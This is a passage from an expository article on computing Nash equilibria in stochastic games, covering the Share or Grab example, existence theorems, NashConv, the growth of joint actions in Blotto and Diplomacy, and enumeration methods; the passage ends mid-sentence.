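# Computing Nash Equilibria in Large Stochastic Games: Why Enumeration Fails and What Replaces It

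## Stochastic games and what counts as a solution

A stochastic game, or Markov game, is a model of several players who act over many rounds in a situation that their actions change. In each round, the game is in one of several states. The players choose their actions simultaneously, each receives a payoff that depends on what everyone chose, and the game moves, partly by chance, to the next state. Examples include firms that reset their prices every quarter, fishing fleets that share one stock, and generals on the board of a war game. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game.

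Solving a stochastic game usually means finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of independent strategies, one per player, from which no player could profit by changing strategy alone. Nash introduced the concept in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* for games where each player chooses once from a finite list and each combination of choices determines every player's payoff. Stochastic games add states and time, but the payoff table still needs an entry for every combination of choices. The number of combinations multiplies with each added player and, where one player controls many units, with each added unit. Methods that work through the whole table therefore soon become impractical as games grow, and most research on large games is about how to avoid doing so.

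### The model

Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, a set of lecture notes, builds the standard model from these parts:

- A finite set of players, numbered 1 to n, and a finite set of states.
- For each player i, a finite set Aᵢ of actions. Where the members of Aᵢ are themselves combinations of smaller choices, such as one order for each of many units, it is a *combinatorial action set*.
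- *Joint actions*. A joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) consists of one action for every player, chosen at the same time.
- Payoffs. Player i receives rᵢ(s, a) when the players take joint action a in state s. The table that lists these numbers for every player and every joint action is the *payoff tensor*.
- Transition probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′.
- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A payoff that arrives t rounds from now counts γᵗ times its face value, so a player's total is r + γr′ + γ²r″ and so on.

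The discount factor keeps the total payoff finite even though play never stops. Shapley's original model had no discounting, but its expected total was finite because every joint action in every state had a positive chance of ending the game. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) shows that if this chance is always at least q and no payoff exceeds M in absolute value, no player can expect to win or lose more than M/q in total. A discount factor of 0.5 is equivalent to ending the game with probability 1/2 after each round.

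A game is *zero-sum* if the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so in a two-player game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. In a *general-sum* game, the payoffs need not add up to zero, and the players' interests may partly coincide.

Share or Grab is a small general-sum example. Two players are in state X, and each chooses Share or Grab. If both Share, each receives 2 and play stays in X. If one Grabs while the other Shares, the grabber receives 3 and the sharer 0. If both Grab, each receives 1. Any Grab ends the game, with payoff 0 from then on. The discount factor is 0.5.

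### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

A *policy* (also called a *strategy*) is a rule that assigns a probability to each of a player's actions. In general, these probabilities may depend on the entire history of play. A *stationary* policy depends only on the current state, so it can be specified with one probability distribution per state. The *support* of a distribution is the set of actions to which it assigns positive probability.

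Once every player has a policy, the value Vᵢ(s) is the total discounted reward player i expects when play starts in state s. If the other players' policies are fixed, their random choices become part of the environment's randomness, and player i faces a one-player problem, a Markov decision process. A policy that earns i the most in that problem is a *best response*. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, each a best response to the others, and an *epsilon-Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no player can gain more than epsilon by deviating alone.

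Most of the literature looks for equilibria in stationary policies. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines a *Markov perfect equilibrium* as a set of stationary policies that is a Nash equilibrium from every possible starting state. If it only had to be an equilibrium from one starting state, a player could deter the others from deviating by threatening a ruinous action in a state that play never reaches, even if the player would not carry out the threat. Deng and colleagues, following Solan and Vieille, count the absence of such empty threats as the main attraction of stationary equilibria, ahead of their simplicity.

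### The stage game at each state

A stationary equilibrium has a useful local description. Take some stationary policies and compute the values Vᵢ that they produce. A player's *continuation value* is what the player expects to earn from the next state onwards under those policies. Adding it, discounted, to the immediate payoff gives

Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vᵢ(s′), with the sum running over all next states s′.

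For a fixed state s, the numbers Qᵢ(s, a) form the payoff table of a one-shot game, the *stage game* at s. The policies are a Markov perfect equilibrium exactly when, at every state, the distributions they prescribe are a Nash equilibrium of that state's stage game.

One half of this is almost immediate. If a player could earn more in the stage game at some state s by switching to another action, the player could take that action once and then return to the old policy. This would earn more from s onwards, so the old policy was not a best response.

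For the other half, if no player can gain in any stage game, then each player's value at each state equals the largest Q-value the player can reach there. This is the Bellman equation of the player's Markov decision process, whose only solution is the best value that any policy can achieve. So no deviation helps, even one that lasts many stages or depends on history.

The stage game depends on the continuation values, which depend on the policies, which must in turn be an equilibrium of the stage game. Games with a fixed last round avoid this circularity because nothing follows the last round, so its continuation values are zero. Farina describes the standard procedure, *backward induction*, which solves the last round as a one-shot game, uses the resulting values as continuation values for the round before, and works back to the start. Endless games can't be solved this way because they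 have no last round to start from.

### Share or Grab, solved

Let v be the value of state X to each player when both use the same policy. The stage game at X then gives a player these payoffs:

| | Other player Shares | Other player Grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 2 + 0.5v | 0 |
| Grab | 3 | 1 |

If the players met for only one round, v would not matter, and each would receive 2 if both shared. Grab would then be better whatever the other player did (3 instead of 2 if the other shared, and 1 instead of 0 if the other grabbed). The one-shot game therefore has a single equilibrium, in which both Grab and each receives 1.

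The stochastic game has more equilibria. If both players always Share, then v = 2 + 0.5v, so v = 4, and the top-left entry is 4. A player who Grabs gets 3 immediately but loses future payoffs worth 2 today, for a total of 3 instead of 4. Sharing is therefore a best response, and the pair of policies is an equilibrium.

If both players instead always Grab, then v = 1. The top-left entry is 2.5, still less than 3, and a player who Shares against a grabber gets 0 instead of 1, so this is also an equilibrium.

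There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Let each Share with probability p. Against such an opponent, Sharing earns p(2 + 0.5v), while Grabbing earns 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. A player randomises willingly only if the two are equal, and both must then equal v. Putting v = 1 + 2p into the first expression gives p(2.5 + p) = 1 + 2p, or

p² + 0.5p − 1 = 0.

The positive solution is p = (√17 − 1)/4, about 0.781, and v = (1 + √17)/2, about 2.56.

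| Equilibrium | Chance that a player Shares | Value v to each player | Stage-game payoff if both Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Grab | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Mixed | about 0.781 | about 2.56 | about 3.28 |
| Always Share | 1 | 4 | 4 |

No other stationary equilibrium exists, even if the players use different strategies. A player's best response is to Grab if the other always Grabs and to Share if the other always Shares. A player is indifferent only if the other Shares with the probability in the middle row.

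The rules of state X are the same in all three rows, but the stage game changes with the value of future play. When that value is low, the stage game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which Grab is always the better choice. It becomes a coordination game when the value is high enough, and Share is then better if the other player is likely enough to Share. An algorithm guaranteed to find a Nash equilibrium may return one worth 4, 2.56 or 1 to each player, so choosing among equilibria is a separate problem.

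Backward induction misses two of the three. If the game ends after a fixed number of rounds, both players Grab in the last round, for a value of 1. In the round before, mutual sharing is worth 2.5, less than the 3 from grabbing, so they Grab again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, whether the game has two rounds or a million. Players can sustain cooperation only when no round is known to be the last.

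The mixed equilibrium also involves an irrational number, (√17 − 1)/4, even though every number in the rules is rational. A one-shot game between two players with rational payoffs always has a rational equilibrium, because each player's indifference equation is linear in the opponent's probabilities. Here the payoff for mutual sharing depends on p through v, so the equation is quadratic.

An algorithm could avoid the square root in Share or Grab by returning one of the other two equilibria, but this is not possible in every game. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, study games in which the players take turns, so only one of them has a real choice in any state. Such games always have a rational stationary equilibrium when there are two players and the data are rational, but Hansen and Nie construct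 three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium is irrational. A program that outputs fractions can only approximate that equilibrium.

### Existence, and what zero-sum play adds

Shapley proved that a stationary equilibrium always exists in two-player zero-sum stochastic games, and his proof also gives an algorithm. A one-shot two-player zero-sum game has a *value*, the amount that the first player can guarantee and that the second can keep the first from exceeding. If no entry of the payoff table changes by more than d, the value changes by at most d.

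We can compute the values of the states in a stochastic game by starting with a guess for each state and updating the guesses repeatedly. Each pass builds the stage games from the current guesses and replaces each guess with the value of its stage game. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d, they differ by at most γd after one pass, because the guesses are multiplied by γ in the stage games. Repeated passes therefore converge to the same values from any starting point. With γ = 0.5, ten passes shrink the error by a factor of about 1,000. Optimal play in the stage games built from the converged values gives each player an optimal stationary policy.

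Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, extended the existence of stationary equilibria to any number of players and to general-sum payoffs. His proof maps each set of stationary policies to the players' best replies, which are the choices at each state that achieve the best value obtainable against the other players' policies. He showed that these sets of best replies are convex and vary with the policies in the way Kakutani's fixed-point theorem requires. The theorem then guarantees an equilibrium, a set of policies in which each player's policy is a best reply to the others. Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, proved a parallel result that allows infinitely many actions, as long as they form a compact set and payoffs vary continuously.

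Fink's proof, unlike Shapley's, does not provide a procedure that converges to the solution. A fixed-point theorem establishes that a point exists without giving an efficient way to find it, and in the general-sum case computing one is hard in the worst case even for two players. Shapley's repeated passes do not carry over, because a general-sum stage game has no single value to use in the next pass. In Share or Grab, passes that start from a guess of 0 go to 1 and stay there. Starting from 4 leads to a stage game with three equilibria, and the outcome depends on which one the procedure selects. Deng and colleagues cite a result by Zinkevich and others that no method in this family, known as value iteration, can find stationary equilibria in arbitrary general-sum games.

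In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria also have the same value for a given player. An equilibrium policy secures that value whatever the opponent does, so a player can compute one without knowing which equilibrium the opponent will choose. By contrast, in Share or Grab, a player who follows the best equilibrium against an opponent who follows the worst receives 0, less than in any of the three equilibria. When players take turns, zero-sum games have optimal policies that use no randomness, whereas Hansen and Nie recall a two-player general-sum example whose only stationary equilibrium is mixed.

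These results depend as much on the number of players as on payoffs summing to zero. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives a three-player zero-sum game in which one player switches between two actions that both bring that player a payoff of 0. In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent's payoff would also stay the same. With three players, the switch lowers one opponent's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 1, and the opponent who lost now has a reason to deviate. The new profile is therefore not an equilibrium, although the original one was and the player who switched gained nothing.

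### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Exact equilibria may be out of reach, so practical work needs a measure of how far a set of policies falls short. A player's *gain* is the value of a best response minus the value of the player's current policy, with everyone else's policies held fixed. *NashConv* is the sum of all players' gains. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium. The largest single gain is the smallest epsilon for which the policies are an epsilon-Nash equilibrium.

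Suppose we round the mixed equilibrium of Share or Grab so that both players Share with probability 0.78. X is then worth about 2.5582 to each of them. The best response is to Grab, which earns 2.56, so each player can gain about 0.0018 by deviating. The rounded strategies are therefore an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with epsilon about 0.0018, and their NashConv is about 0.0036. In the one-shot version, each player can gain 1 by deviating from mutual sharing, so NashConv is 2.

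NashConv lies between the largest gain and n times the largest gain, so a small NashConv guarantees a small epsilon. Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*, divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result *average deviation incentive*, though they drop the divisor in their derivations. A reported number therefore means little unless the reader knows which convention was used. Payoff scale also matters. Hansen and Nie multiply all totals by 1 − γ, which would halve every value and every epsilon in Share or Grab.

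NashConv, the sum of the players' gains from deviating, can also stay the same while the largest gain changes. In a small two-player zero-sum game from Li and Huang, the first player may end the game and win 1, or pass the move to the second player, who may take 1 from the first or take nothing. If the first player passes and the second takes nothing, each could gain 1 by deviating, so NashConv is 2 and the largest gain is 1. If the second player takes the 1 instead, that player can gain nothing by deviating, but the first could gain 2 by ending the game, moving from −1 to +1. NashConv is still 2, but the largest gain is now 2 as well. A researcher who wants a guarantee for each player should therefore report the maximum.

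### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently. Two weaker concepts drop that requirement. Imagine a mediator who draws a joint action from a publicly known distribution μ and tells each player, in private, only that player's part. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player, having heard the recommendation, expects to gain by doing something else. It is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player gains by refusing to listen and committing in advance to one fixed action. With u for the payoffs, the coarse condition for every player i and every fixed action b is

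Σ μ(a) · uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ μ(a) · uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over all joint actions a, and a₋ᵢ stands for the others' part of a. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

In the stage game of Share or Grab with v fixed at 4, each player gets 4 if both share and 1 if both grab, while in a mismatch the grabber gets 3 and the sharer 0. A mediator flips a fair coin to decide whether to recommend Share to both players or Grab to both, so each player knows the other's recommendation. If the other follows it, a player told to Share gets 4 by complying and 3 by deviating, and a player told to Grab gets 1 by complying and 0 by deviating. This scheme is therefore a correlated equilibrium, worth 2.5 to each player. Independent choices could not reproduce it, because two players who each share half the time would mismatch in half of all rounds.

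With only two actions per player, the correlated and coarse conditions coincide, because committing to Share changes something only when the recommendation would have been Grab. With three or more actions, they can differ, and a coarse correlated equilibrium may recommend an action that a player would not want to follow after hearing it. The same definitions apply in a stochastic game, with joint policies in place of joint actions. In one-shot games, both kinds of equilibrium are easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium, but they require a shared signal that independent players may not have.

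## How the number of joint actions grows

Every equilibrium condition above compares payoffs across joint actions, so the computation needed to work from the full table depends on how many joint actions there are. That number can grow because there are more players, because each player has more options, or because a single action combines several smaller choices. Discussions of large games often don't distinguish these causes, but they increase the number at different rates, and a method that addresses one may not help with another.

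### Players, options and units

If each of n players has m actions, there are mⁿ joint actions, so each extra player multiplies the count by m. Gemp and colleagues mention a two-player game with 888 actions per player that arose in training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. That game has 788,544 joint actions. A game with seven players and 888 actions each would have about 4 × 10²⁰.

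The number of joint actions grows more slowly with the number of actions per player, m, than with the number of players, n. Doubling m multiplies the count by 2ⁿ, which is 4 for two players and 128 for seven. For a fixed n, the count is a polynomial in m of degree n.

The action set can also be combinatorial. A player who controls k units and picks one of b options for each has m = bᵏ actions. With n such players there are bᵏⁿ joint actions, so for a given b the number depends only on the total number of units, kn. For example, twelve units with ten options each give 10¹² joint actions whether two or four players divide them equally, though each player has a million actions in the first case and a thousand in the second.

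### The cost of writing the game down

A stochastic game needs a payoff tensor at every state, so with S states it has n·S·mⁿ payoffs. It also has S²·mⁿ transition probabilities, one for each state, joint action and next state. The transition table is the larger of the two whenever there are more states than players. For a game with 100 states:

| Players | Actions per player | Joint actions per state | Payoffs | Transition probabilities |
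|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 20,000 | 1 million |
| 2 | 20 | 400 | 80,000 | 4 million |
| 7 | 10 | 10 million | 7 billion | 100 billion |
| 2 | 100,000 (5 units, 10 options each) | 10 billion | 2 × 10¹² | 10¹⁴ |

A set of stationary policies takes only n·S·m probabilities. In the seven-player row that is 7,000 numbers, while the game takes 107 billion, or roughly 430 gigabytes at four bytes each. In the last row even the policies take 20 million numbers, because each player has many actions. A player with a combinatorial action set can write down a mixed strategy only if the strategy has small support.

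Two other sources of exponential growth disappear once the stage game replaces the whole game. Deng and colleagues point out that a deterministic policy picks one action at each state, so a player has m to the power S such policies, or 10¹⁰⁰ with 10 actions and 100 states. Gan and Majumdar (2025) stress in *Value-Set Iteration* that the number of possible histories also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Stationary policies ignore the history, and the stage game deals with one state at a time, but there are still mⁿ joint actions at that state.

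### Colonel Blotto

In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly spreads a fixed number of coins over several battlefields, and whoever puts the most coins on a field wins it. With 10 coins and 3 fields, each action corresponds to a row of 10 coins and 2 dividers. The dividers take 2 of the 12 positions, so a player has 12 · 11 / 2 = 66 actions. Four players then have 66⁴ = 18,974,736 joint actions, and a full table holds about 76 million payoffs.

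Each field can receive from 0 to 10 coins, so the formula bᵏ, which treats the three choices as independent, would give 11³ = 1,331 actions per player, but the budget allows only 66. A fourth field raises that number to 286. Gemp and colleagues also test a three-player game on four fields, which has about 23 million joint actions, more than the four-player game on three fields.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers. On each turn, the players secretly write one order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect at the same time. Published figures for the game's size look inconsistent mainly because some are for one player's choices and others are for all seven players' combined choices.

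*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that a player can have up to 17 units, with an average of 26 valid orders each. With 17 units, that makes 26¹⁷, or roughly 10²⁴, combinations, which is consistent with the paper's statement that a player often has more than 10²⁰ legal actions on a turn. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives the same average but a maximum of 34 units per player. The lower maximum is correct for normal play because a player who holds 18 of the board's 34 supply centres, the provinces that entitle a player to units, has already won.

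*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) reports 10²¹ to 10⁶⁴ legal joint actions per turn for all seven players together. Anthony and colleagues replayed 21,831 human games and counted the orders that were legal on the board at each turn. The largest movement phase had about 2 × 10⁶⁴ combinations, or about 78 orders per unit if all 34 units were on the board. This is far more than the roughly 10⁴⁸ combinations that 34 units would have at an average of 26 orders each.

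Such a number is plausible in a crowded position, because a unit can also support the moves of nearby units, and each one adds possible orders. The first turn, with 22 units and about 10 orders each, has about 2 × 10²² combinations. The median movement phase has about 6 × 10⁴⁵, close to the result of assuming the average of 26 orders per unit on a nearly full board. So 10⁶⁴ is an observed extreme, and 10⁴⁶ is a better figure for a typical turn.

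Both figures are also far below mⁿ. Seven players with 10²⁰ actions each would have 10¹⁴⁰ joint actions, but they can't all have that many at once, because the 34 supply centres they share limit their units. If one player has 17 units, the other six can have at most 17 between them.

There are even fewer different outcomes than legal combinations. An order to support a move has no effect if nobody makes that move, so many joint actions lead to the same next position. Anthony and colleagues mention this but do not estimate how much it would reduce the count.

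### Symmetric games

Many games have some regularity that makes the full table redundant. In a *symmetric game*, all players have the same actions, and a player's payoff depends only on the player's own action and on how many of the others chose each action. It doesn't matter who chose what. The number of different line-ups is then

(m + n − 1)! / (n! · (m − 1)!).

Gemp and colleagues apply this to a game in which each of seven players picks one of 21 trained Diplomacy programs to play for them. The game has 21⁷ = 1,801,088,541 joint actions, so a full table, with seven payoffs for each, would take up about 50 gigabytes. Only 888,030 line-ups are distinct if we ignore which player picked which program.

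The number of payoffs to store is about five times larger, because players in the same line-up who chose different programs receive different payoffs. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman (2023), in *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs*, store one payoff for each action and each line-up of the other n − 1 players. Here that is 21 × 230,230 = 4,834,830 numbers, or about 19 megabytes at the same precision.

Exploiting symmetry helps most when a game has many players. A symmetric game with 100 players and 3 actions has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ joint actions, but Wiedenbeck and Brinkman's method needs only 15,150 payoffs. Symmetry helps much less when each player has many actions, because it can merge at most n! joint actions into one line-up in an n-player game. In four-player Blotto, which is symmetric, it reduces the 19 million joint actions to 864,501 line-ups, a factor of about 22, compared with the limit of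 4! = 24.

Real games are often not symmetric. In Diplomacy, Russia starts with four units and most other powers with three, and each power starts in a different place on the map. The game in which players choose programs to play for them is symmetric only if the powers are assigned to the programs at random. When players fall into a few types, such as buyers and sellers, and those of the same type are interchangeable, Wiedenbeck and Brinkman's data structures still apply within each type.

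### Pairwise payoffs

In a *polymatrix game*, every pair of players plays a separate two-player game, each player uses the same action in all of their games, and a player's total payoff is the sum of their payoffs from these games. Storing the whole game then takes n(n − 1)m² numbers. With 7 players and 21 actions each, that is 18,522 numbers, compared with 12.6 billion in the full table.

The assumption is that no third player can change how two players' actions affect each other. A position that Anthony and colleagues use to explain the rules of Diplomacy violates it. France orders its army in Paris into Burgundy, with support from Marseille. Germany may also try to enter Burgundy, and Italy may attack Marseille, which cancels the support. France fails only if both interfere. If only Germany does, France's two units beat Germany's one, and if only Italy does, nobody contests Burgundy.

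Suppose entering Burgundy is worth 1 to France and failing is worth 0. With France's orders fixed, its payoff in a pairwise game would be the sum of one term that depends on Germany's orders and one that depends on Italy's. Germany's interference alone doesn't change the payoff, so Germany's term must be the same whether or not it interferes. The same is true of Italy's term. France would then still get 1 when both interfere, but the true payoff is 0.

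Stochastic games need a stricter condition, because the stage game also contains continuation values. Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, prove that with more than two players, the stage game stays pairwise for all continuation values only if the payoffs are pairwise and the transition probabilities are a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action. This is because any interaction between two players in the transitions would enter a third player's stage game as a three-way effect. If some players do not interact directly, only players linked to everyone else may influence the next state.

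Such a transition rule amounts to drawing one player at random and letting that player's action alone determine the next state. Three-player Share or Grab, in which the game continues only if all three share, does not fit this rule. One Grab lowers the chance of continuing from 1 to 0, so if that chance were a sum of separate terms, one per player, two Grabs would lower it to −1, which is impossible. Park and colleagues themselves write that the structure "may be fragile". *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) still relies on the same rule, which covers some natural cases, including games where players take turns.

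### Local interaction and taking turns

In a *graphical game*, each player's payoff can depend in any way on the actions of at most k players, including that player. *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (2014) gives the game's size as on the order of n·mᵏ instead of n·mⁿ, which is a considerable saving only when k is much smaller than n. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (2013) explains that players can still affect distant players indirectly, because each neighbour reacts to its own neighbours.

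The locality assumption fails when payoffs depend on everyone's actions, for example through a market price or a shared fish stock. It can also fail when the next state depends on everyone's actions, because the continuation values then do too, and the stage game is no longer local even if the immediate payoffs are. In Diplomacy, orders mostly affect nearby provinces, but victory depends on the count of centres across the whole map.

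*Action-graph games* combine local interaction with a form of symmetry. A player's payoff depends on how many players chose the same or related actions. For example, ice-cream sellers choosing a stretch of beach care only about how many competitors are close by. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (Daskalakis, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2008) studies these games, which Bhat and Leyton-Brown introduced. This representation fails where a rival's identity matters, for instance because one seller charges much less.

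In a *turn-based* stochastic game, one player's action at each state determines everyone's payoffs and the next state (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, 2022). Describing the game then takes n·S·m payoffs and S²·m transition probabilities, with no n in the exponent. Gan and Majumdar allow a fixed number of players to act together at each state, which puts that number in the exponent instead of n. Simultaneous games can't simply be rewritten as turn-based ones. If the players in Diplomacy wrote their orders in turn and in public, the last player would know everyone else's orders, which would change the game.

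For one state with 7 players and 21 actions each, the payoff counts are:

| Form | Payoffs to store | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | n·mⁿ | 12.6 billion |
| Symmetric | m·(m + n − 2)! / ((n − 1)!(m − 1)!) | 4,834,830 |
| Graphical, with k = 3 | n·m³ | 64,827 |
| Polymatrix | n(n − 1)m² | 18,522 |
| Turn-based | n·m | 147 |

### Payoffs from a short program

All of these are special cases of a *succinct game*, which has a short description from which a computer can work out any payoff. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) formally requires a circuit that computes the entries of the payoff tensor and whose size is polynomial in the number of players and strategies. *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017) describes a similar definition by Papadimitriou, in which the internal workings of the algorithm that returns the payoffs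 don't matter.

Diplomacy's rules are succinct in this sense, since they determine the next position from the orders without dice. Its stage games have no short formula, because their payoffs include continuation values, which depend on how everyone plays afterwards and which the rules don't specify. The game of choosing among 21 programs has no short formula either, because each entry in its payoff table is a win rate that researchers can only estimate by having the programs play.

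Even a cleverer encoding cannot give every game a short description. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (2015) gives a counting argument for games without chance. A rule that assigns one of S next states to each state and joint action has S·mⁿ entries, each with S possible values. Any encoding that distinguishes all these rules must use at least about S·mⁿ·log₂ S bits for some of them. A game therefore has a short description only if it has some regularity to exploit.

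A short description also saves only storage, because a method that evaluates every joint action still has to make mⁿ evaluations, whether it looks the payoffs up or computes them. Limiting the interactions between players reduces that number but doesn't shorten each player's own list of actions. If every Diplomacy player has 10²⁰ actions, even a purely pairwise version of the game needs 7 · 6 · 10⁴⁰, or about 4 × 10⁴¹, payoffs. The two-player variant that Bakhtin and colleagues also study, France against Austria, has only one pair of players, so the pairwise form saves nothing.

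## Four kinds of enumeration and where each one breaks

Even when the payoffs have a short description, an exhaustive method has to list joint actions, policies or supports, or else pass over all the states repeatedly and solve the stage game at each one. Some of these lists grow too long to finish, and some leave out the equilibrium. Solving every stage game can fail even when each step is feasible to compute.

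### Checking every joint action

The simplest search is for a *pure* equilibrium, in which every player plays one action with certainty. For each joint action, the program checks whether any player could get a higher payoff by switching actions while the others keep theirs. If no player could, the joint action is an equilibrium.

Four-player Blotto with 10 coins and 3 fields has 19 million joint actions, each with 4 · 65 = 260 possible deviations, so a naive check for pure Nash equilibria makes up to 4.9 billion comparisons. A better program finds each player's best replies to every combination of the other players' actions, then keeps the joint actions in which every player's action is a best reply. With n players and m actions each, it reads each of the n·mⁿ payoffs about twice.

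This is easy at Blotto's size. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (Gemp, Marris and Piliouras, 2023) reports that the pure-equilibrium search in Gambit, a free library of game-theory software, took 45 seconds on this game and 72 seconds on the three-player game with four fields. If the time grew in proportion to the table's size, the 45-second search would take about an hour with a fifth player, more than three days with a sixth and almost nine months with a seventh.

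The search also misses every equilibrium in which a player randomises. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The loser always wants to switch, so the search rejects all four joint actions and returns nothing, although the game has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random.

Blotto does have pure equilibria. In 36 of them, every player puts all ten coins on one field, with two players sharing a field and the other two each alone on one. The two who share already tie, and they can't do better by moving coins because an opponent has ten coins on every field.

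In a symmetric equilibrium, all players use the same strategy. None of these equilibria is symmetric, and no pure equilibrium of this game can be. If all four players chose the same allocation, one of them could take two coins from the fullest field, add one to each of the other two fields, and win both outright. Gemp and colleagues need a symmetric equilibrium to rank strategies, because otherwise each player's strategy could give a different ranking, so in Blotto they have to look for a mixed one.

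### Listing deterministic policies

In a stochastic game, the counterpart of a pure action is a deterministic stationary policy. With m actions in each of S states, each player has m^S such policies, so n players have m^(nS) combinations. To test one combination, a program solves S linear equations per player to find the value of each state to that player. It then checks whether any player could gain by changing one action at one state. If nobody can, the policies form a Markov perfect equilibrium.

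Each test takes little compute, so the method works on very small games. In 2005, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, tested every deterministic policy in thousands of random games in which two players take turns. Their largest games had 5 states and 10 actions, which makes 10⁵ joint policies, because only one player chooses at each state. If both players chose at every state, there would be 10¹⁰ joint policies with 5 states and 10²⁰⁰ with 100 states.

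Some games also have no deterministic equilibrium, even when players take turns and see everything. Zinkevich and colleagues give an example with two states and a discount factor of 3/4. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 in state 2, and each can *keep* the game in the current state or *send* it to the other one.

| Choice | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps (state 1) | 1 | 0 |
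| Player 1 sends (state 1) | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 keeps (state 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends (state 2) | 0 | 0 |

Each player prefers that the other one moves. In each of the four deterministic joint policies, one player gains by switching. The values below are for the state where that player chooses.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Who gains by switching | Value before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Keeps | Player 1 | 4 to 9 |
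| Sends | Keeps | Player 2 | 4 to about 5.14 |
| Sends | Sends | Player 1 | 0 to 4 |
| Keeps | Sends | Player 2 | 0 to 4 |

Each switch leads to the next row, and the last leads back to the top, so the improvements never end. In a single-player game, a program can start from any policy and improve it until no improvement is left, so it never needs the full list. The only stationary equilibrium here is mixed, in which player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

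At most about 5% of the turn-taking games in the random sample had no deterministic stationary equilibrium. The problem arises more easily when players move simultaneously, because a single state with the payoffs of matching pennies is enough to cause it.

### Enumerating supports

To find mixed equilibria, a program can guess which actions each player uses and then solve for the probabilities. For each combination of supports, it takes three steps:

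1. Require that all the actions in a player's support earn that player the same expected payoff, since nobody willingly mixes a better action with a worse one.
2. Solve these equations for the probabilities, which must be positive and add up to 1.
3. Check that no action outside the support would earn more.

The stage game of Share or Grab with v fixed at 4 is small enough to work through by hand. Each player gets 4 if both share and 1 if both grab. If only one grabs, the grabber gets 3 and the sharer gets 0. Each player has three possible supports (Share alone, Grab alone, or both), so there are nine combinations.

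| Supports | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both players Share | Sharing earns 4, grabbing would earn 3 | Equilibrium worth 4 |
| Both players Grab | Grabbing earns 1, sharing would earn 0 | Equilibrium worth 1 |
| One Shares, the other Grabs (2 combinations) | The sharer earns 0 and could earn 1 | Rejected |
| One mixes, the other does not (4 combinations) | The mixer's two actions earn 4 and 3, or 0 and 1, and never the same | Rejected |
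| Both mix | 4p = 3p + (1 − p), so p = 1/2 | Equilibrium worth 2 |

The search finds all three equilibria of this stage game, but only the one worth 4 is consistent with the assumption that v is 4. The other two would change the continuation value and therefore the stage game. To apply the method to the whole stochastic game, a program has to guess a support for every player at every state and treat the continuation values as further unknowns. In Share or Grab, the unknown continuation value made the equation quadratic.

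An action set of size m has 2^m − 1 non-empty subsets, so n players have (2^m − 1)ⁿ combinations of supports. Two players with 10 actions each have about a million, and two players with 20 actions each have about 10¹². For four-player Blotto with 66 actions, the number is

(2⁶⁶ − 1)⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁹.

If we look only for symmetric equilibria, we have to guess one support instead of four, but there are still 7 × 10¹⁹ candidates. A program that checks a billion per second would need more than 2,000 years to try them all.

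Programs can search faster by trying small supports first if some equilibrium uses few actions. Gemp and colleagues report that simple search methods of this kind seem to scale better than some more elaborate solvers on standard test games. The early stages of the search are still long. In Blotto, there are 19 million combinations of one-action supports, the same as the number of joint actions, and allowing up to two actions per player raises the total to about 2.4 × 10¹³. The ordering does not help if the only symmetric equilibria use many actions.

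### Why a third player makes the equations harder

With two players, the equations for a given pair of supports are linear because an action's expected payoff is a sum over the opponent's actions, and each term contains one unknown probability. Player 1's indifference conditions involve only player 2's probabilities, and vice versa, so a program can solve two separate linear systems.

With three players, each term contains the product of two opponents' probabilities. In general, an action's expected payoff is

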